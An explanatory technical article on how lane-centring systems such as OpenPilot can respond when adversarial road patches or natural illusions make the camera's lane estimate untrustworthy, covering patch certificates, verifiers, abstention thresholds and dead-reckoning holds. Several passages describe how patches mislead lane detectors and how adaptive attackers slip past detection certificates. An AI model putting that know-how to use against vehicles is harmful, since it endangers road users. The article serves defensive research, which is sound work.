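# What a lane-keeping car should do when it cannot trust its view of the lane

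## Lane keeping, road patches and the three ways to respond

A lane-keeping system is software that steers a car to stay in its lane. Some versions nudge the wheel only when the car is about to cross a line. Others, usually called lane centring, steer continuously. Most rely on a front camera because lane lines are paint and exist only as a visual pattern. As a result, anything that looks enough like that paint can change the car's steering.

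Researchers have built road patches that deliberately make a camera's view of the lane unreliable, and defences that flag when the view has become unreliable. When a defence raises a flag, the car is still moving at speed, and its steering software has lost its only trustworthy description of the lane. The car can keep steering by the last description it had, slow down and stop, or hand the steering to the driver.

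### From camera frame to steering command

*Dirty Road Can Attack* (Sato, Shen and colleagues, 2020) divides lane centring into detecting the lane, calculating a steering angle and turning the wheel. *End-to-end Uncertainty-based Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks to Automated Lane Centering* (Jiao, Liang and colleagues, 2021) details these steps for OpenPilot, a driver-assistance system that much of this research uses because its code is public.

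Software typically crops each camera frame to the part that shows the road, and a neural network marks points along the left and right lane lines. Lane lines hardly change from one frame to the next, so the network also uses information from earlier frames to steady its output. Other code then fits a smooth curve through the points. OpenPilot's network also produces a confidence score for each line and a "predicted path", which is a direct estimate of where the car should go. Together, these outputs make up the lane estimate, the system's current description of the lane lines and the path ahead.

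The planner turns the lane estimate into a desired path by averaging the left line, the right line and the predicted path, with the confidence scores as weights. If the lines are faint, the predicted path counts for more. A controller then finds the steering angle that would best follow the desired path, given how the car moves and how far the wheels can turn. OpenPilot repeats this cycle about 20 times a second, and each planned path reaches about 100 m ahead.

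The last step limits the effect of errors. In the cars that Sato and colleagues studied, the steering could change by at most 0.25° in each 10-millisecond control step. Five steps fit between two frames, so even an absurd command from one corrupted frame turns the steering by no more than 1.25° before the next frame arrives. At 72 km/h, that moves the car sideways by about 0.3 mm. An attacker therefore has to mislead the camera over many frames in a row. For the same reason, a defence can reject one frame with almost no effect on the car, but rejecting many in a row causes problems.

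### Surfaces that mislead the camera

A road patch is a sticker, painted area or printed surface that someone puts on the road to mislead lane perception. In simulations by Sato and colleagues, patches that resembled dirty road repairs caused OpenPilot to steer out of its lane within about a second. Jing, Tang and colleagues showed in *Too Good to Be Safe* that a real Tesla Model S detected a few unobtrusive markings as a lane and followed them.

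That Tesla ran software from 2018, and it is unclear how much of this carries over to newer cars. There is little evidence on lane centring in current production cars. *Invisible Triggers, Visible Threats! Road-Style Adversarial Creation Attack for Visual 3D Detection* (2025) provides indirect evidence, since it concerns networks that detect objects rather than lanes. Its posters, textured like ordinary road surface, still succeeded about 20% of the time after the networks had received extra training against such attacks.

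Some road surfaces are misleading even though nobody has tampered with them. In *Benchmarking the Robustness of Autonomous Driving to Environmental Illusions*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) rendered 14 kinds of natural illusion in a driving simulator, including shadows, reflections and tyre marks. The accuracy of conventional lane detectors fell by 5.27% on average, and their F1 score, which penalises both missed lines and false ones, fell by 10.49%. Shadows reduced accuracy the most. When the researchers let driving software steer through such scenes, it made wrong decisions that led to accidents. A car may well stop trusting its view of the lane, therefore, on roads that nobody has attacked, and probably more often than on roads that somebody has.

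### Certificates, alarms and abstention

A certificate is a mathematical proof, for one camera frame, that no patch within a stated size could have changed the output unnoticed, whatever its pattern. *CrossCert* (2024), which deals with image classifiers, separates two guarantees. Under certified detection, a patch cannot change the output without raising an alarm. Certified recovery is stronger, because the patched image gets the same answer as the clean one and the car could drive on. *Certified Defences Against Adversarial Patch Attacks on Semantic Segmentation* (2022) extends both to networks that label every pixel of an image. In one of its examples of certified detection, many road and building pixels are certified in the clean image but lose their certificates once a patch appears in the scene. A car would have to react to this kind of loss. Some lane detectors label pixels, but OpenPilot's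 fits curves, so a certificate for road pixels is not yet a certificate for a lane estimate.

A patch detector raises an alarm when a frame shows signs of a patch, and the alarm may or may not come with a guarantee. The survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) lists one detector, SentiNet, that picks out suspicious regions of the image. Jiao and colleagues used a much cruder signal. They noticed that OpenPilot's confidence score drops sharply as the car nears a dirty road patch and stays fairly level otherwise, so they treated a drop below a threshold as an alarm. A detector without a guarantee is only known to work against the attacks its designers tried. *AD²* (2026), which detects false signals injected into a car's camera, assumes an attacker who does not know how the detector works. It also mentions switching to a backup controller after an alarm, but leaves that to future work. Jiao and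 colleagues had complained years earlier that most defences address only sensing and perception and neglect what the car does afterwards.

Abstention means that the perception system withholds a lane estimate that it cannot certify or that a detector has flagged. It does not establish that there was an attack, since the frame may contain a patch, a shadow, or nothing unusual. The fallback is whatever the car does next. Standards use the word more narrowly. FAME's *Driving automation fallback* (2025), an entry in a European glossary, applies the term to a person who takes over the driving or an automated system that brings the car to a state of minimal risk. Steering by an old lane estimate would not qualify, but for lane keeping it has to count as a fallback because it is often the first thing a car can do.

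### Who is watching the road

The right response depends largely on whether a person is ready to steer. To decide what they can assume about the driver, designers usually use the scale of driving automation from SAE, the engineering society. ISO/SAE's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021) sets out six levels, from 0 to 5. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, and the driver must supervise throughout. At Level 3, the driver may look away but must respond to a takeover request, a signal to resume control. In most cars that have lane centring, it is a Level 2 feature. Assistance that only nudges the wheel falls outside the scale because it acts momentarily and the driver is still driving.

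A level describes the role the design assigns to the driver, not what the driver is actually doing. The taxonomy is explicit that someone who neglects the road while using a driver-assistance feature still has the role of driver. A Level 2 designer may therefore assume an attentive driver in the sense that the design gives someone that job, but it takes experiments and road data to show whether the person does it. Even an attentive driver may not be holding the wheel. According to S&P Global's *Why level 2+ is outpacing level 3 autonomous driving* (2026), the more advanced Level 2 systems allow hands-free motorway driving while the car monitors the driver. A hands-free driver who is watching the road still has to reach for the wheel to take over.

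At Level 3 the designer cannot even assume that the person in the driver's seat is watching. SAE calls this person a fallback-ready user, who is "receptive" to requests to intervene and to evident failures, according to FAME's *DDT fallback-ready user* (2025). A slow drift toward the lane line is not an evident failure to someone reading email. Even after a clear signal, the person needs time to respond. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina cited in ΤΑ ΝΕΑ's *«Κενό γράμμα» η υπόσχεση για αυτοκίνητα χωρίς οδηγό έως το 2028* (2026), says a Level 3 car that reaches its limits must keep driving itself for 6 seconds or more, and probably much more. A Level 3 car that abstains therefore needs some other way to steer for those seconds. When a Level 2 car abstains and stops steering, the driver is at least supposed to be watching, though that is little help if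 the driver is not.

Almost all assisted-driving systems on the market are Level 2, according to TimesLIVE's *Carmakers advance ‘eyes-off’ driving as safety and liability concerns grow* (2026). S&P Global reports that BMW is discontinuing its Level 3 system this year, and it expects Mercedes-Benz to drop its own from two models. But Volkswagen has begun testing a Level 3 system in Hefei and aims for deliveries next year, Lambert (2026) reports in *Volkswagen gets L3 autonomous driving test permit in China, eyes 2027*.

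### How much room the car has

The lateral margin is the distance a centred car can drift sideways before it touches the lane line. For a lane of width L and a car of width C,

lateral margin = (L − C) / 2.

A car 2.13 m wide, centred in a 3.6 m motorway lane, has (3.6 − 2.13) / 2 = 0.735 m on each side. Sato and colleagues use this figure for a Toyota RAV4 on highways. For local roads they use 0.285 m, which corresponds to a 2.7 m lane.

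The car's width includes its mirrors, so the tyres reach the paint slightly later than the figure suggests. But the figure also assumes that the car is centred, which can overstate the margin. Sato and Chen (2021), in *On Robustness of Lane Detection Models to Physical-World Adversarial Attacks*, point out that the human drivers in their recorded data did not always keep to the middle. A car 20 cm left of centre has a margin of 0.535 m on the left and 0.935 m on the right, and an attacker or a bend may use up the smaller one.

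### Hold, slow or stop, hand over

Holding means steering for a limited time by the last trusted lane estimate. This requires a good, recent estimate, which is plausible in OpenPilot because each plan covers about 100 m of road and the car advances only a metre or two before the next one. Jiao and colleagues used this overlap between plans. Their system stores the outputs of the last seven frames (0.35 seconds of driving) and, after an alarm, steers by the one with the highest confidence. The estimate still becomes less reliable quickly, because the car is driving towards its far end, which was the least certain part. If a patch had already distorted the estimate before the alarm, the car will steer by that error.

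Slowing gives the car more time, because it covers less road for each second it goes without a fresh estimate of the lane. If the car keeps slowing, the response becomes a minimal-risk manoeuvre, usually a controlled stop. Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium's *Minimal Risk Condition Behaviors* (2019) gives SAE's definition of the state this manoeuvre aims for, which is one that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. The car needs a safe place to stop and enough perception to get there. Connected Automated Driving's *dynamic driving task fallback* notes that some Level 3 features may stop by themselves when there is a clear shoulder next to the lane but not when there is none. Stopping in the lane removes the need for a shoulder, but the car still has to steer while it brakes, and it ends up stationary in traffic.

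Handing over control assumes the driver is ready to take over. Takeover time runs from the takeover request to the driver's first deliberate control input. The time budget runs from the same request until the automation stops steering or the car reaches the hazard. If the takeover time is longer than the time budget, either nobody is steering for the difference or the car reaches the hazard before the driver responds. Stopping steering without any signal to the driver is a silent failure rather than a handover.

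In practice a car would chain these responses, starting with a hold, and the later steps would depend on how long the hold lasts. A handover nearly always includes a hold, because something must steer while the driver looks up. Jiao and colleagues combine holding with hard braking and do not involve the driver. The ISO/SAE taxonomy illustrates another chain for Level 3, in which the user takes over after a failure or, if the user does not, the car falls back on something like a stop in its lane. A fuller version would hold and alert the driver at the same time, slow down while waiting, and stop if no one took the wheel. Approval rules prescribe parts of such a chain for some systems.

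### A car at 108 km/h

Suppose a car is travelling at 108 km/h (30 m/s) in the middle of a 3.6 m motorway lane, with 0.735 m to spare on each side. The road ahead has a rectangle of darker asphalt with pale smears across it, which could be a repair. When the car is 40 m away from it, the certificate fails for the current frame and then for the frames that follow.

The 40 m distance comes from experiments by Jiao and colleagues, but their simulated car was doing 72 km/h and had 2 seconds before it reached the patch. The car here has 1.33 seconds, or about 26 frames. It cannot stop in time, because stopping within 40 m would take a constant deceleration of 11.25 m/s², which is more than gravity and more than ordinary road tyres normally deliver. The driver is also unlikely to be steering by then. Sato and colleagues use 2.5 seconds as an average reaction time to a road hazard, and in that time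 the car travels 75 m, which puts it 35 m onto the dark surface.

The length of the patch also matters. Jiao and colleagues used a 96 m patch in their experiments, and the car needs 136 m and about 4.5 seconds at constant speed to get clear of it. A plan that reached 100 m ahead when the certificate failed would end 36 m before the far edge. With the 36 m patch that Sato and colleagues used, the same plan would extend 24 m past the far edge.

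## Guarantees and detector tests: what a missing certificate or an alarm means

The certificate for the car at 108 km/h failed 40 m before the dark asphalt. How informative this failure is depends on how often certificates fail where there is no patch. The best evidence on this comes from segmentation networks, which label every pixel in an image.

### How Demasked Smoothing certifies a pixel

Demasked Smoothing, the method in *Certified Defences Against Adversarial Patch Attacks on Semantic Segmentation*, was in 2022 the first patch certificate for segmentation, as far as its developers knew. It works with any existing segmentation network and needs no retraining. In detection mode it has four steps:

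1. **Mask.** The software copies the frame several times and blanks out one vertical column in each copy. It spaces the columns so that any patch up to the stated width lies wholly inside at least one of them. In a frame 1,000 pixels wide, ten columns of 190 pixels are enough for patches up to 100 pixels wide.
2. **Fill in.** An inpainting network, which guesses the missing part of a picture from its surroundings, fills each blank column.
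3. **Segment.** The segmentation network labels every pixel in the original frame and in each filled copy.
4. **Compare.** A pixel passes if the original and all the copies give it the same label. Otherwise the software raises an alert for that pixel.

The proof uses the copy in which the column hides the whole patch. That copy gets the same labels whether it is made from the clean frame or the patched one. If a pixel passes in the clean frame, its label there matches its label in this copy. If it also passes in the patched frame, its label there matches the same copy, so the two frames give it the same label. A patch that changes the label of a pixel that passes in the clean frame must therefore cause an alert.

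When the researchers left the columns black instead of filling them, the network treated them as objects in the scene, and the share of certified pixels fell from 63% to 21% in a test on 200 images.

On ADE20K, a collection of everyday indoor and outdoor photographs, the method certified 63% of pixels on average against a patch covering 1% of the image. Results were only moderate for large classes such as road and building, where the network recognised 71% of the area and the certificates covered 57%.

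Recovery mode hides much more of each frame. It cuts the frame into columns as wide as the patch and shows each column in exactly one of five copies, so every copy contains about a fifth of the scene and the inpainting network invents the rest. A patch can straddle two neighbouring columns, which means it can spoil at most two copies. The five segmentations then vote on each pixel. If all five agree, a patch could turn two votes and the other three would still win. In general the method needs

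K ≥ 2T + 1,

where K is the number of copies and T is the largest number that one patch can touch.

In recovery mode, the researchers certified 46% of pixels against a patch half the size (0.5% of the image). The car would also have to use the result of the vote as its view of the road, even when no patch was present. On clean images, the average overlap between predicted and true regions was only 25% with the vote, compared with 53% for an ordinary segmentation.

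Both modes are slow. In detection mode, certifying the 2,000 validation images took about 2 hours on five data-centre graphics processors, or 3.6 seconds per image. OpenPilot has only 0.05 seconds to process each frame, which is 1/72 of that time, and a car's computer is less powerful than those five processors.

### What a car can prove while driving

The detection guarantee covers only pixels that would have passed in the clean frame, and a car on a patched road never has the clean frame. Suppose the copy that hides the patch mislabels a bit of bare road as a lane line. In the clean frame, the original's label for that pixel would differ from the copy's, causing a false alert. An attacker can design the patch so that the original and all the other copies make the same mistake. The labels then match, so there is no alert, and the car detects a lane line that is not there.

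Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems*, tested how serious this loophole is for image classifiers, which give one label to a whole picture. The leading detectors failed to certify about one image in four on ImageNet, a standard photo collection, and most attacks on the uncertified images went through without a warning. Their own detector, HiCert, also warns when the classifier is unsure about any masked copy. With a patch covering 2% of the image, this narrowed the gap between the share of images classified correctly and the share certified from 9.1 percentage points to 0.1. They accept that more clean images will trigger warnings, and compare these to false alerts in earthquake detection. The comparison suits a checkpoint, where someone can be sent for a second inspection, better than a car at motorway speed.

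Recovery mode avoids this problem. If the frame in hand differs from the clean frame by one patch, then the clean frame is a one-patch variation of the frame in hand, so a proof that covers every such variation also covers the clean frame, even though nobody has seen it. The appendix to *Certified Defences Against Adversarial Patch Attacks on Semantic Segmentation* concludes that only recovery mode can give a guarantee for the frame in hand. To estimate how often such a proof would succeed on a patched frame, the researchers had to certify clean images against two patches at once. They certified 42% of pixels for patches covering 0.1% of the image, and presented this as a toy example.

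Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) proved in *MRCert* that the masking methods that lead in image classification can never certify an image on which a patch has fooled the underlying classifier. These methods may still recover the right label, but they issue a certificate only if every masked copy gets the same label as the unmasked image, and the copy that hides the patch no longer does. A car with this kind of defence could therefore have the right answer but no way to confirm it. MRCert uses more masks and separate tests for clean and patched images. On ImageNet pictures where a patch covering half a percent of the image had fooled the classifier, it certified the right label for 35%, while PatchCURE, the strongest earlier method of this type, certified none. MRCert takes about 2.4 seconds per image on one graphics processor.

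Other recent work addresses related tasks. *PatchDEMUX* (Jacob et al., 2025) extends certificates to images with several labels by treating each label as a separate yes-or-no question, and *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026) deals with road signs. None of these methods certifies a lane estimate, and the speed problem remains.

### Why a missing certificate is weak evidence of an attack

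Demasked Smoothing raised false alerts for about 20% of correctly labelled pixels on clean images. This is unsurprising because blanking a column can remove the only feature that identified an object, and the inpainting network may fill the gap with something else.

PatchCURE's figures can be used to estimate roughly how strongly a missing certificate indicates an attack. On clean ImageNet pictures, it gave a correct and certified label 63.5% of the time for the smaller patch size. Some of the other pictures may have been certified with a wrong label, so between 18% and 37% of clean pictures had no certificate. Every picture on which an attack had fooled the classifier also lacked one. A missing certificate was therefore only about three to six times as likely on a successfully attacked picture as on a clean one. If patches are rare, nearly all missing certificates will come from clean frames.

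A missing certificate means that hiding one part of the frame changed the lane estimate, so the estimate may be fragile even if there has been no attack.

Certificates have the opposite weakness when the patch is larger than the assumed size. The proof needs one column that hides the whole patch, and a patch on the road grows in the image as the car approaches. For a camera with a 50° horizontal field of view, a patch as wide as a 3.6 m lane fills about 10% of the frame's width at 40 m, 19% at 20 m, and 39% at 10 m. The 63% figure is for a patch covering 1% of the frame's area, for example a tenth of its width by a tenth of its height. With columns designed for that width, the guarantee would lapse almost as soon as the car came within 40 m. Wider columns would restore it, but they would also hide most of the nearby lane, and the inpainting network would have to guess where the lines run.

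### An alarm from a lane verifier

An alarm without a guarantee can be stronger evidence than a missing certificate. In *Model-Agnostic Defense for Lane Detection against Adversarial Attack*, Xu, Ju and Wagner (2021) built a verifier that checks each lane line after the lane detector has found it. The verifier fits a curve through the line's points, takes a short slice of the image across the line at each pixel along the curve, and stacks the slices into a straight strip of 128 by 40 pixels. This removes most of the effect of bends and perspective, so real lines look much the same and a small three-layer network can classify each strip as a real or fake line. Xu and colleagues trained the network on real lines from TuSimple, a public set of driving images, and on fakes they made by drawing curves that start on a real line and drift away from it with distance.

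The verifier was placed after LaneNet, a published lane detector, and tested against two sorts of attacker. A non-adaptive attacker tries to fool only the lane detector, and an adaptive attacker tries to fool the verifier as well. The verifier's threshold was set to wrongly flag about 5% of real lines. It caught 99.5% of the fake lines that came from a square patch of fixed size in the image, whether or not the attacker was adaptive. When the patch shrank with distance, like a sheet about 3 feet square lying on the road, the verifier caught 98.3% of non-adaptive fakes and 97.7% of adaptive ones. When the attacker could change every pixel of the image slightly, it caught 96.1% of non-adaptive fakes and 90.2% of adaptive ones.

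All this cost 3 milliseconds per frame and reduced the rate from 29.8 to 27 frames per second, which is still above OpenPilot's 20.

A 5% false-alarm rate is far too high for driving, and a stricter threshold lets more attacks through. For adaptive attacks, Xu and colleagues give these figures:

| Real lines wrongly flagged | Fakes missed, fixed-size patch | Fakes missed, patch scaled with distance | Fakes missed, slight change to every pixel |
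|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7.1% | 9.9% | 49.6% |
| 2% | 2.1% | 5.6% | 21.0% |
| 5% | 0.5% | 2.0% | 8.2% |
| 10% | 0.3% | 1.0% | 4.8% |

At the 1% setting, the verifier flags about 90% of fake lines from the scaled patch and 1% of real lines. An alarm is therefore about 90 times as likely on a fake line as on a real one, compared with three to six times for a missing certificate. This comparison is rough because the tests differ.

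The verifier might not do as well on a road. The adaptive attack worked in two stages, first against the lane detector and then against the verifier, and the second stage could undo part of the first. When Xu and colleagues repeated the stages in a cycle against the whole image, the verifier missed 4.4% of fakes instead of 9.8%. Since repetition weakened the attack, a stronger one probably exists, and they leave a joint attack on both networks to future work. They also edited the images digitally and used patches that distorted only the nearby part of a line, whereas the dirty road patches of Sato and colleagues cover the whole lane. Xu and colleagues leave open what the car should do after an alarm.

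### From certified pixels to one decision per frame

A car either uses the lane estimate from a frame or does not. It cannot abstain on just 20% of the pixels, so it needs a rule for combining thousands of pixel results into one decision.

Massena, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation*, provide a way to set this up. The designer chooses the set S of pixels that matter and the share γ of them that must be safe. The frame passes if

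(number of certified pixels in S) / (number of pixels in S) ≥ γ.

Massena and colleagues certify a street image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels in about 0.1 seconds, far faster than Demasked Smoothing, but their certificates cover only tiny changes spread over the whole image. The total size of these changes is about 0.1, on a scale where turning one black pixel white counts as 1. A patch that changed 10,000 pixels by half their range would have a size of 50. The rule works with any pixel certificate, so it can also be applied to patches, though without this speed. When they compare methods, they also count abstentions as errors, reasoning that a missing answer hampers any system that needs it.

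The hard part is choosing S. It has to include the lane lines and the road surface between and beside them, because an attacker can add a false line instead of erasing a real one. Demasked Smoothing has trouble here because it cannot give a useful limit on how many uncertified pixels a patch could turn into a given class.

A single threshold for the whole lane would be a mistake. If each line is 15 cm wide, the two lines make up about 8% of a 3.6 m lane. With γ at 90%, a frame could pass even if no pixel of either line were certified. A designer would need one threshold for the lines and another for the surface around them.

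Counting pixels also gives more weight to the road just ahead of the car. On a flat road, half of the image rows covering the stretch from 10 m to 100 m ahead show only its first 8 m. A frame could pass because those 8 m are certified, even if the far part of the lane, which the car needs in order to hold, has no certificate. Counting metres of lane line would make more sense than counting pixels.

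A designer could also compare lane estimates directly instead of pixels. The software would compute a lane position from the original frame and from every masked copy, and pass the frame only if every copy's estimate is within a distance δ of the original's. The copy that hides the patch is the same for the clean and the patched frame. If both frames pass, each frame's estimate is within δ of that copy's estimate, so the two differ by at most 2δ. With δ at 10 cm, a patch could shift the estimate by at most 20 cm unnoticed, well inside the motorway margin of 73.5 cm. This would suit a system like OpenPilot that fits curves, and it gives the limit in units that matter for steering.

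It would have the same limitation as any detection guarantee, since the clean frame must pass too. OpenPilot's network also carries over information from earlier frames. Masking the patch in the current frame does not remove its effect on that information, so the masks would have to cover the earlier frames as well.

### When to abstain

Chow's rule, which comes from C. K. Chow's work on character recognition in the 1950s and later, gives the threshold at which a system should refuse to answer. Let p be the probability that the lane estimate is wrong, given everything the system can observe. Let C_error be the cost of steering by a wrong estimate and C_abstain the cost of abstaining, both measured against the cost of steering by a correct one. Using the estimate has an expected cost of p × C_error, so the system should abstain when

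p > C_abstain / C_error.

If steering by a wrong estimate is 1,000 times as costly as abstaining, the car should abstain whenever p exceeds 0.1%.

Suppose one frame in a million shows a working patch, which would be about one 4.5-second encounter in every 1,250 hours of driving. A missing certificate raises the probability of a patch to between 3 and 6 in a million. An alarm from the verifier at its 1% setting raises it to about 90 in a million, or 0.009%. Neither probability is high enough to justify abstaining over a patch by the 1,000-to-1 standard. Shadows and worn markings also add to p, and may well account for most of it on a poorly marked road.

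How much evidence the car needs depends on the fallback. Holding for a single frame does almost no harm, so even weak evidence can justify it. A takeover request interrupts the driver, and a stop on a motorway can cause a crash, so it would make sense to require much stronger evidence for either. A missing certificate could then start a brief hold, but the car would need more evidence before it did anything else.

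Chow's rule treats p as a matter of chance. But an attacker chooses where to put a patch and may want the car to abstain, so a threshold based on average roads could be badly wrong on a particular road.

### False abstentions and waiting for a run of failures

At 20 frames per second, a car processes 72,000 frames an hour. If it wrongly abstains on 1% of them, it abstains 720 times an hour, or once every 5 seconds. No driver would put up with that many takeover requests. The verifier would do worse, because the car needs two lines and either can cause a false alarm. At the 5% setting, if errors are independent, it would flag at least one line in nearly 10% of clean frames, or about 7,000 frames an hour.

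The usual remedy is a persistence filter, which reacts only after k consecutive failures. If each clean frame fails independently with probability q, k in a row fail with probability q^k. With q at 1%, requiring two failures reduces the 720 abstentions an hour to about 7, and requiring three reduces them to one every 14 hours. The filter adds k/20 seconds of delay, which is 0.15 seconds for three frames.

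Errors in neighbouring frames are not independent. At 108 km/h the car moves only 1.5 m between frames, so a shadow that spoils one frame is still there in the next. Suppose that 1% of clean frames still fail, but that each failure has a 90% chance of being followed by another. The 720 failed frames in an hour then come in about 72 runs, averaging ten frames each. A filter that waits for five failures in a row would still let through 47 false abstentions an hour. One that waits for twenty would let through about 10, after a delay of a full second. The 90% is only an illustration. A designer would have to measure the real figure on recorded drives, because a false-alarm rate for separate images, such as the one Xu and colleagues report, does not show how often one failure follows another.

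The filter also weakens detection, because a single miss restarts the count. At its 1% setting, the verifier catches about 90% of fakes from the scaled patch. If its misses were independent, it would catch five in a row only 59% of the time. Reacting to, say, four failures in the last six frames would tolerate up to two misses but cause more false abstentions.

How long the car can safely wait depends on how far a corrupted estimate can move it in the meantime. One bad frame hardly matters, but if the steering keeps turning at its maximum rate, the sideways movement grows with the cube of the time. At 72 km/h, the car can move about 4 cm in five frames and about 30 cm in ten. Even in the worst case, a five-frame filter would therefore use little of the margin, but a ten-frame filter could use all 28.5 cm of it on a local road.

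## Calculation: how long the last trusted lane estimate can be held

A filter that waits for five bad frames delays the car's response by a quarter of a second. After that, the car has to steer by something other than the current camera image. If the designer has provided nothing else, the controller has no valid input. According to *Self-Healing Visual Recovery for Autonomous Ground Vehicles Using Camera-Only Visual Odometry* (2026), a line-following vehicle in that position stops or drifts indefinitely. Simple arithmetic shows roughly how long holding the last trusted lane estimate can prevent this.

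### Frozen steering and dead reckoning

The simplest hold freezes the steering command, so the wheels keep the angle they had at the last trusted frame. On a straight road the car goes straight on, and in a steady bend it keeps turning at the same rate. This works until the road's curvature changes. It also leaves small errors uncorrected. If the front wheels of a car with a 2.7 m wheelbase point 0.05° off, the car follows a curve with a radius of roughly 3 km (ignoring tyre slip).

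The other kind of hold uses dead reckoning, working out a position from the distance and direction travelled since the last known one. The car stores the last trusted lane estimate, measures its own movement and steers to stay inside that lane. Wheel sensors supply its speed, and a gyroscope supplies its yaw rate, which is how fast it turns about its vertical axis.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Research on Lane a Compensation Method Based on Multi-Sensor Fusion*, give a full version of the method. They describe the lane by a cubic curve,

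y = c₀ + c₁x + c₂x² + c₃x³,

where x is the distance ahead and y the distance to the side. The four coefficients stand for the car's offset from the lane, its heading relative to the lane, the bend of the road, and how quickly that bend changes. The software then updates the curve without the camera:

1. It works out from the speed and yaw rate how far the car has moved and turned since the last update.
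2. It finds the point on the remembered lane directly beside the car's new position. The distance to that point is the new offset.
3. It compares the car's direction with the lane's direction at that point, which gives the new heading.
4. It reads the bend at the new position off the old curve, on the assumption that the bend keeps changing at the same rate.

Li and colleagues get the speed from satellite positioning and an accelerometer instead of wheel sensors, but use the same geometry. Others have built similar methods. *Predictive virtual lane method using relative motions between a vehicle and lanes* also moves the coefficients of a cubic from one step to the next. Rose, in a master's thesis at Auburn University, combined inertial measurements with the last known lane coefficients until the camera found the lane again. *Enhanced Lane Tracking Algorithm Using Ego-Motion Estimator for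 Fail-Safe Operation* adds the assumption that the lane width is constant.

### How the sideways error grows

Let e₀ be the sideways error at the last trusted frame, θ the heading error in radians, and v the speed. A car that points slightly the wrong way moves sideways at a speed of vθ. Suppose its path also curves differently from the lane, by a curvature error κ (curvature is 1 divided by the radius of a bend). The heading error then grows by vκ every second, and the sideways speed by v²κ. Adding this up over a time t gives

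e(t) = e₀ + vθt + ½v²κt².

In dead reckoning the car follows the remembered bend, so the growing term comes mainly from the gyroscope. If the gyroscope has a constant bias b, in radians per second, the computed heading is off by a further bt after t seconds, and

e(t) = e₀ + vθt + ½vbt².

An error in the remembered curvature would add the v² term here too.

In this example, the car is travelling at 30 m/s with 0.735 m to spare on each side. When the certificate failed, its lane estimate was 0.1 m off to one side and its heading was 0.1° off. If the steering freezes straight ahead just as the road enters a bend with a radius of 1,000 m, the car reaches the lane line after 1.1 seconds. If it uses dead reckoning instead, with a gyroscope bias of 0.1° per second, it reaches the line after 4.0 seconds. By then, the starting offset accounts for 0.10 m of the error, the heading error for 0.21 m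 and the gyroscope bias for 0.42 m.

The two growing terms can be compared directly, because a bias of b has the same effect as a curvature error of b/v. At 30 m/s, a bias of 0.1° per second steers the car along a bend with a radius of about 17 km. Motorway bends are far tighter, so dead reckoning lasts longer as soon as the road curves.

The 1.1 seconds probably understates how long frozen steering can keep the car in its lane, because it assumes the bend starts abruptly, and most bends tighten gradually. If the curvature increases steadily over 100 m, the car takes 2.3 seconds to reach the line. Both results assume that all the errors push the car in the same direction. Often they won't, but a designer has to assume they do to get a limit rather than an average.

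### How good real sensors are

The result depends mostly on the gyroscope figure. Bosch's *SMI860 combined inertial sensor for vehicle dynamics control* (2018), a data sheet for a stability-control sensor, allows the zero reading to shift by 2 to 3° per second over the sensor's life and temperature range. With an uncorrected bias of 3° per second, the car in the example would reach the line after 0.9 seconds, sooner than with frozen steering on the sudden bend.

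A car therefore has to estimate the bias while it drives. Li and colleagues treat the gyroscope's reading as the true yaw rate plus a slowly changing bias and random noise. A Kalman filter, which weighs a prediction against new measurements according to how uncertain each is, then compares the accumulated reading with the heading from satellite positioning and attributes part of the difference to bias. Noise matters much less than bias because random errors largely cancel out. The SMI860's noise is 0.1° per second. At 100 independent readings a second, that noise would put the heading off by about 0.02° after 4 seconds, while a constant bias of the same size would put it off by 0.4°.

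More expensive sensors tend to have a smaller bias. Bosch's *Inertial measurement unit base*, a data sheet for a unit meant partly for bridging the loss of a camera, gives a typical shift over temperature of 0.04° per second. That would extend the hold to 5.7 seconds. But this is a one-sigma value, so if the errors follow a normal distribution, about a third will be larger. The 0.1° per second used in the example is two and a half times the typical value, and about 1 case in 80 would exceed it. It is a reasonable allowance for a good sensor, or for a cheap one whose bias the car has recently estimated.

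With no gyroscope bias, the heading error would end the hold after 12 seconds. A heading error of 0.1° is easy to make from a camera image. The starting offset may also be larger than 0.1 m. *Predictive Control for Driving under Uncertain Road Geometry Estimated from Onboard Vision* (2025) reports that centrelines estimated from a camera on a test track were 14 cm off on average after smoothing, and 29 cm off at worst. The bends there were probably much tighter than on a motorway, so these figures are only a rough guide. With a starting offset of 29 cm, the dead-reckoning hold in the example shrinks from 4.0 to 3.2 seconds.

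Errors in wheel speed matter less. If the speed reading is 1% off, the car drives an arc whose radius is 1% off. On a bend with a 1,000 m radius, this puts the car about 3 cm to the side of its intended path after 75 m.

Sensor errors also vary from one stretch of road to the next. *Wheel-GINS* (2025), which tests dead reckoning during satellite outages, found different drift rates at different points of the same drive, even for outages of equal length. A hold time based on average drift would be too long wherever drift is faster than average.

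### How long the car has to bridge

The hold has to last until the camera has a clean view again. If the certificate first fails at a distance d from a patch of length L, then

bridging time = (d + L) / v.

If the hold begins 40 m before a 36 m patch and the car is travelling at 30 m/s, the hold lasts 2.5 seconds, including 1.3 seconds before the car reaches the patch. Dead reckoning can cover this with some room to spare, since its error at the far edge is 0.40 m. With frozen steering, if the road starts to bend when the hold begins, the car crosses the line after 34 m, before it reaches the patch. The 96 m patch requires a hold of 4.5 seconds, during which the dead-reckoning error grows to 0.88 m and would put the car over the line. The better Bosch sensor would keep the error to 0.55 m.

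Requiring three good frames before the system trusts its view again would add 0.15 seconds to the hold. However, the road just in front of the car is still clean for the first 1.3 seconds, so a system that could tell which part of the image to trust might keep correcting its offset and heading until the car reached the patch. It would then need to hold the last estimate for only 1.2 seconds.

Speed affects both the bridging time and the hold:

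| Speed | Time to cover 76 m | Frozen steering reaches the line after | Dead reckoning reaches the line after | Distance covered by dead reckoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 54 km/h | 5.1 s | 2.3 s | 6.0 s | 91 m |
| 72 km/h | 3.8 s | 1.7 s | 5.1 s | 102 m |
| 108 km/h | 2.5 s | 1.1 s | 4.0 s | 121 m |
| 126 km/h | 2.2 s | 1.0 s | 3.7 s | 128 m |

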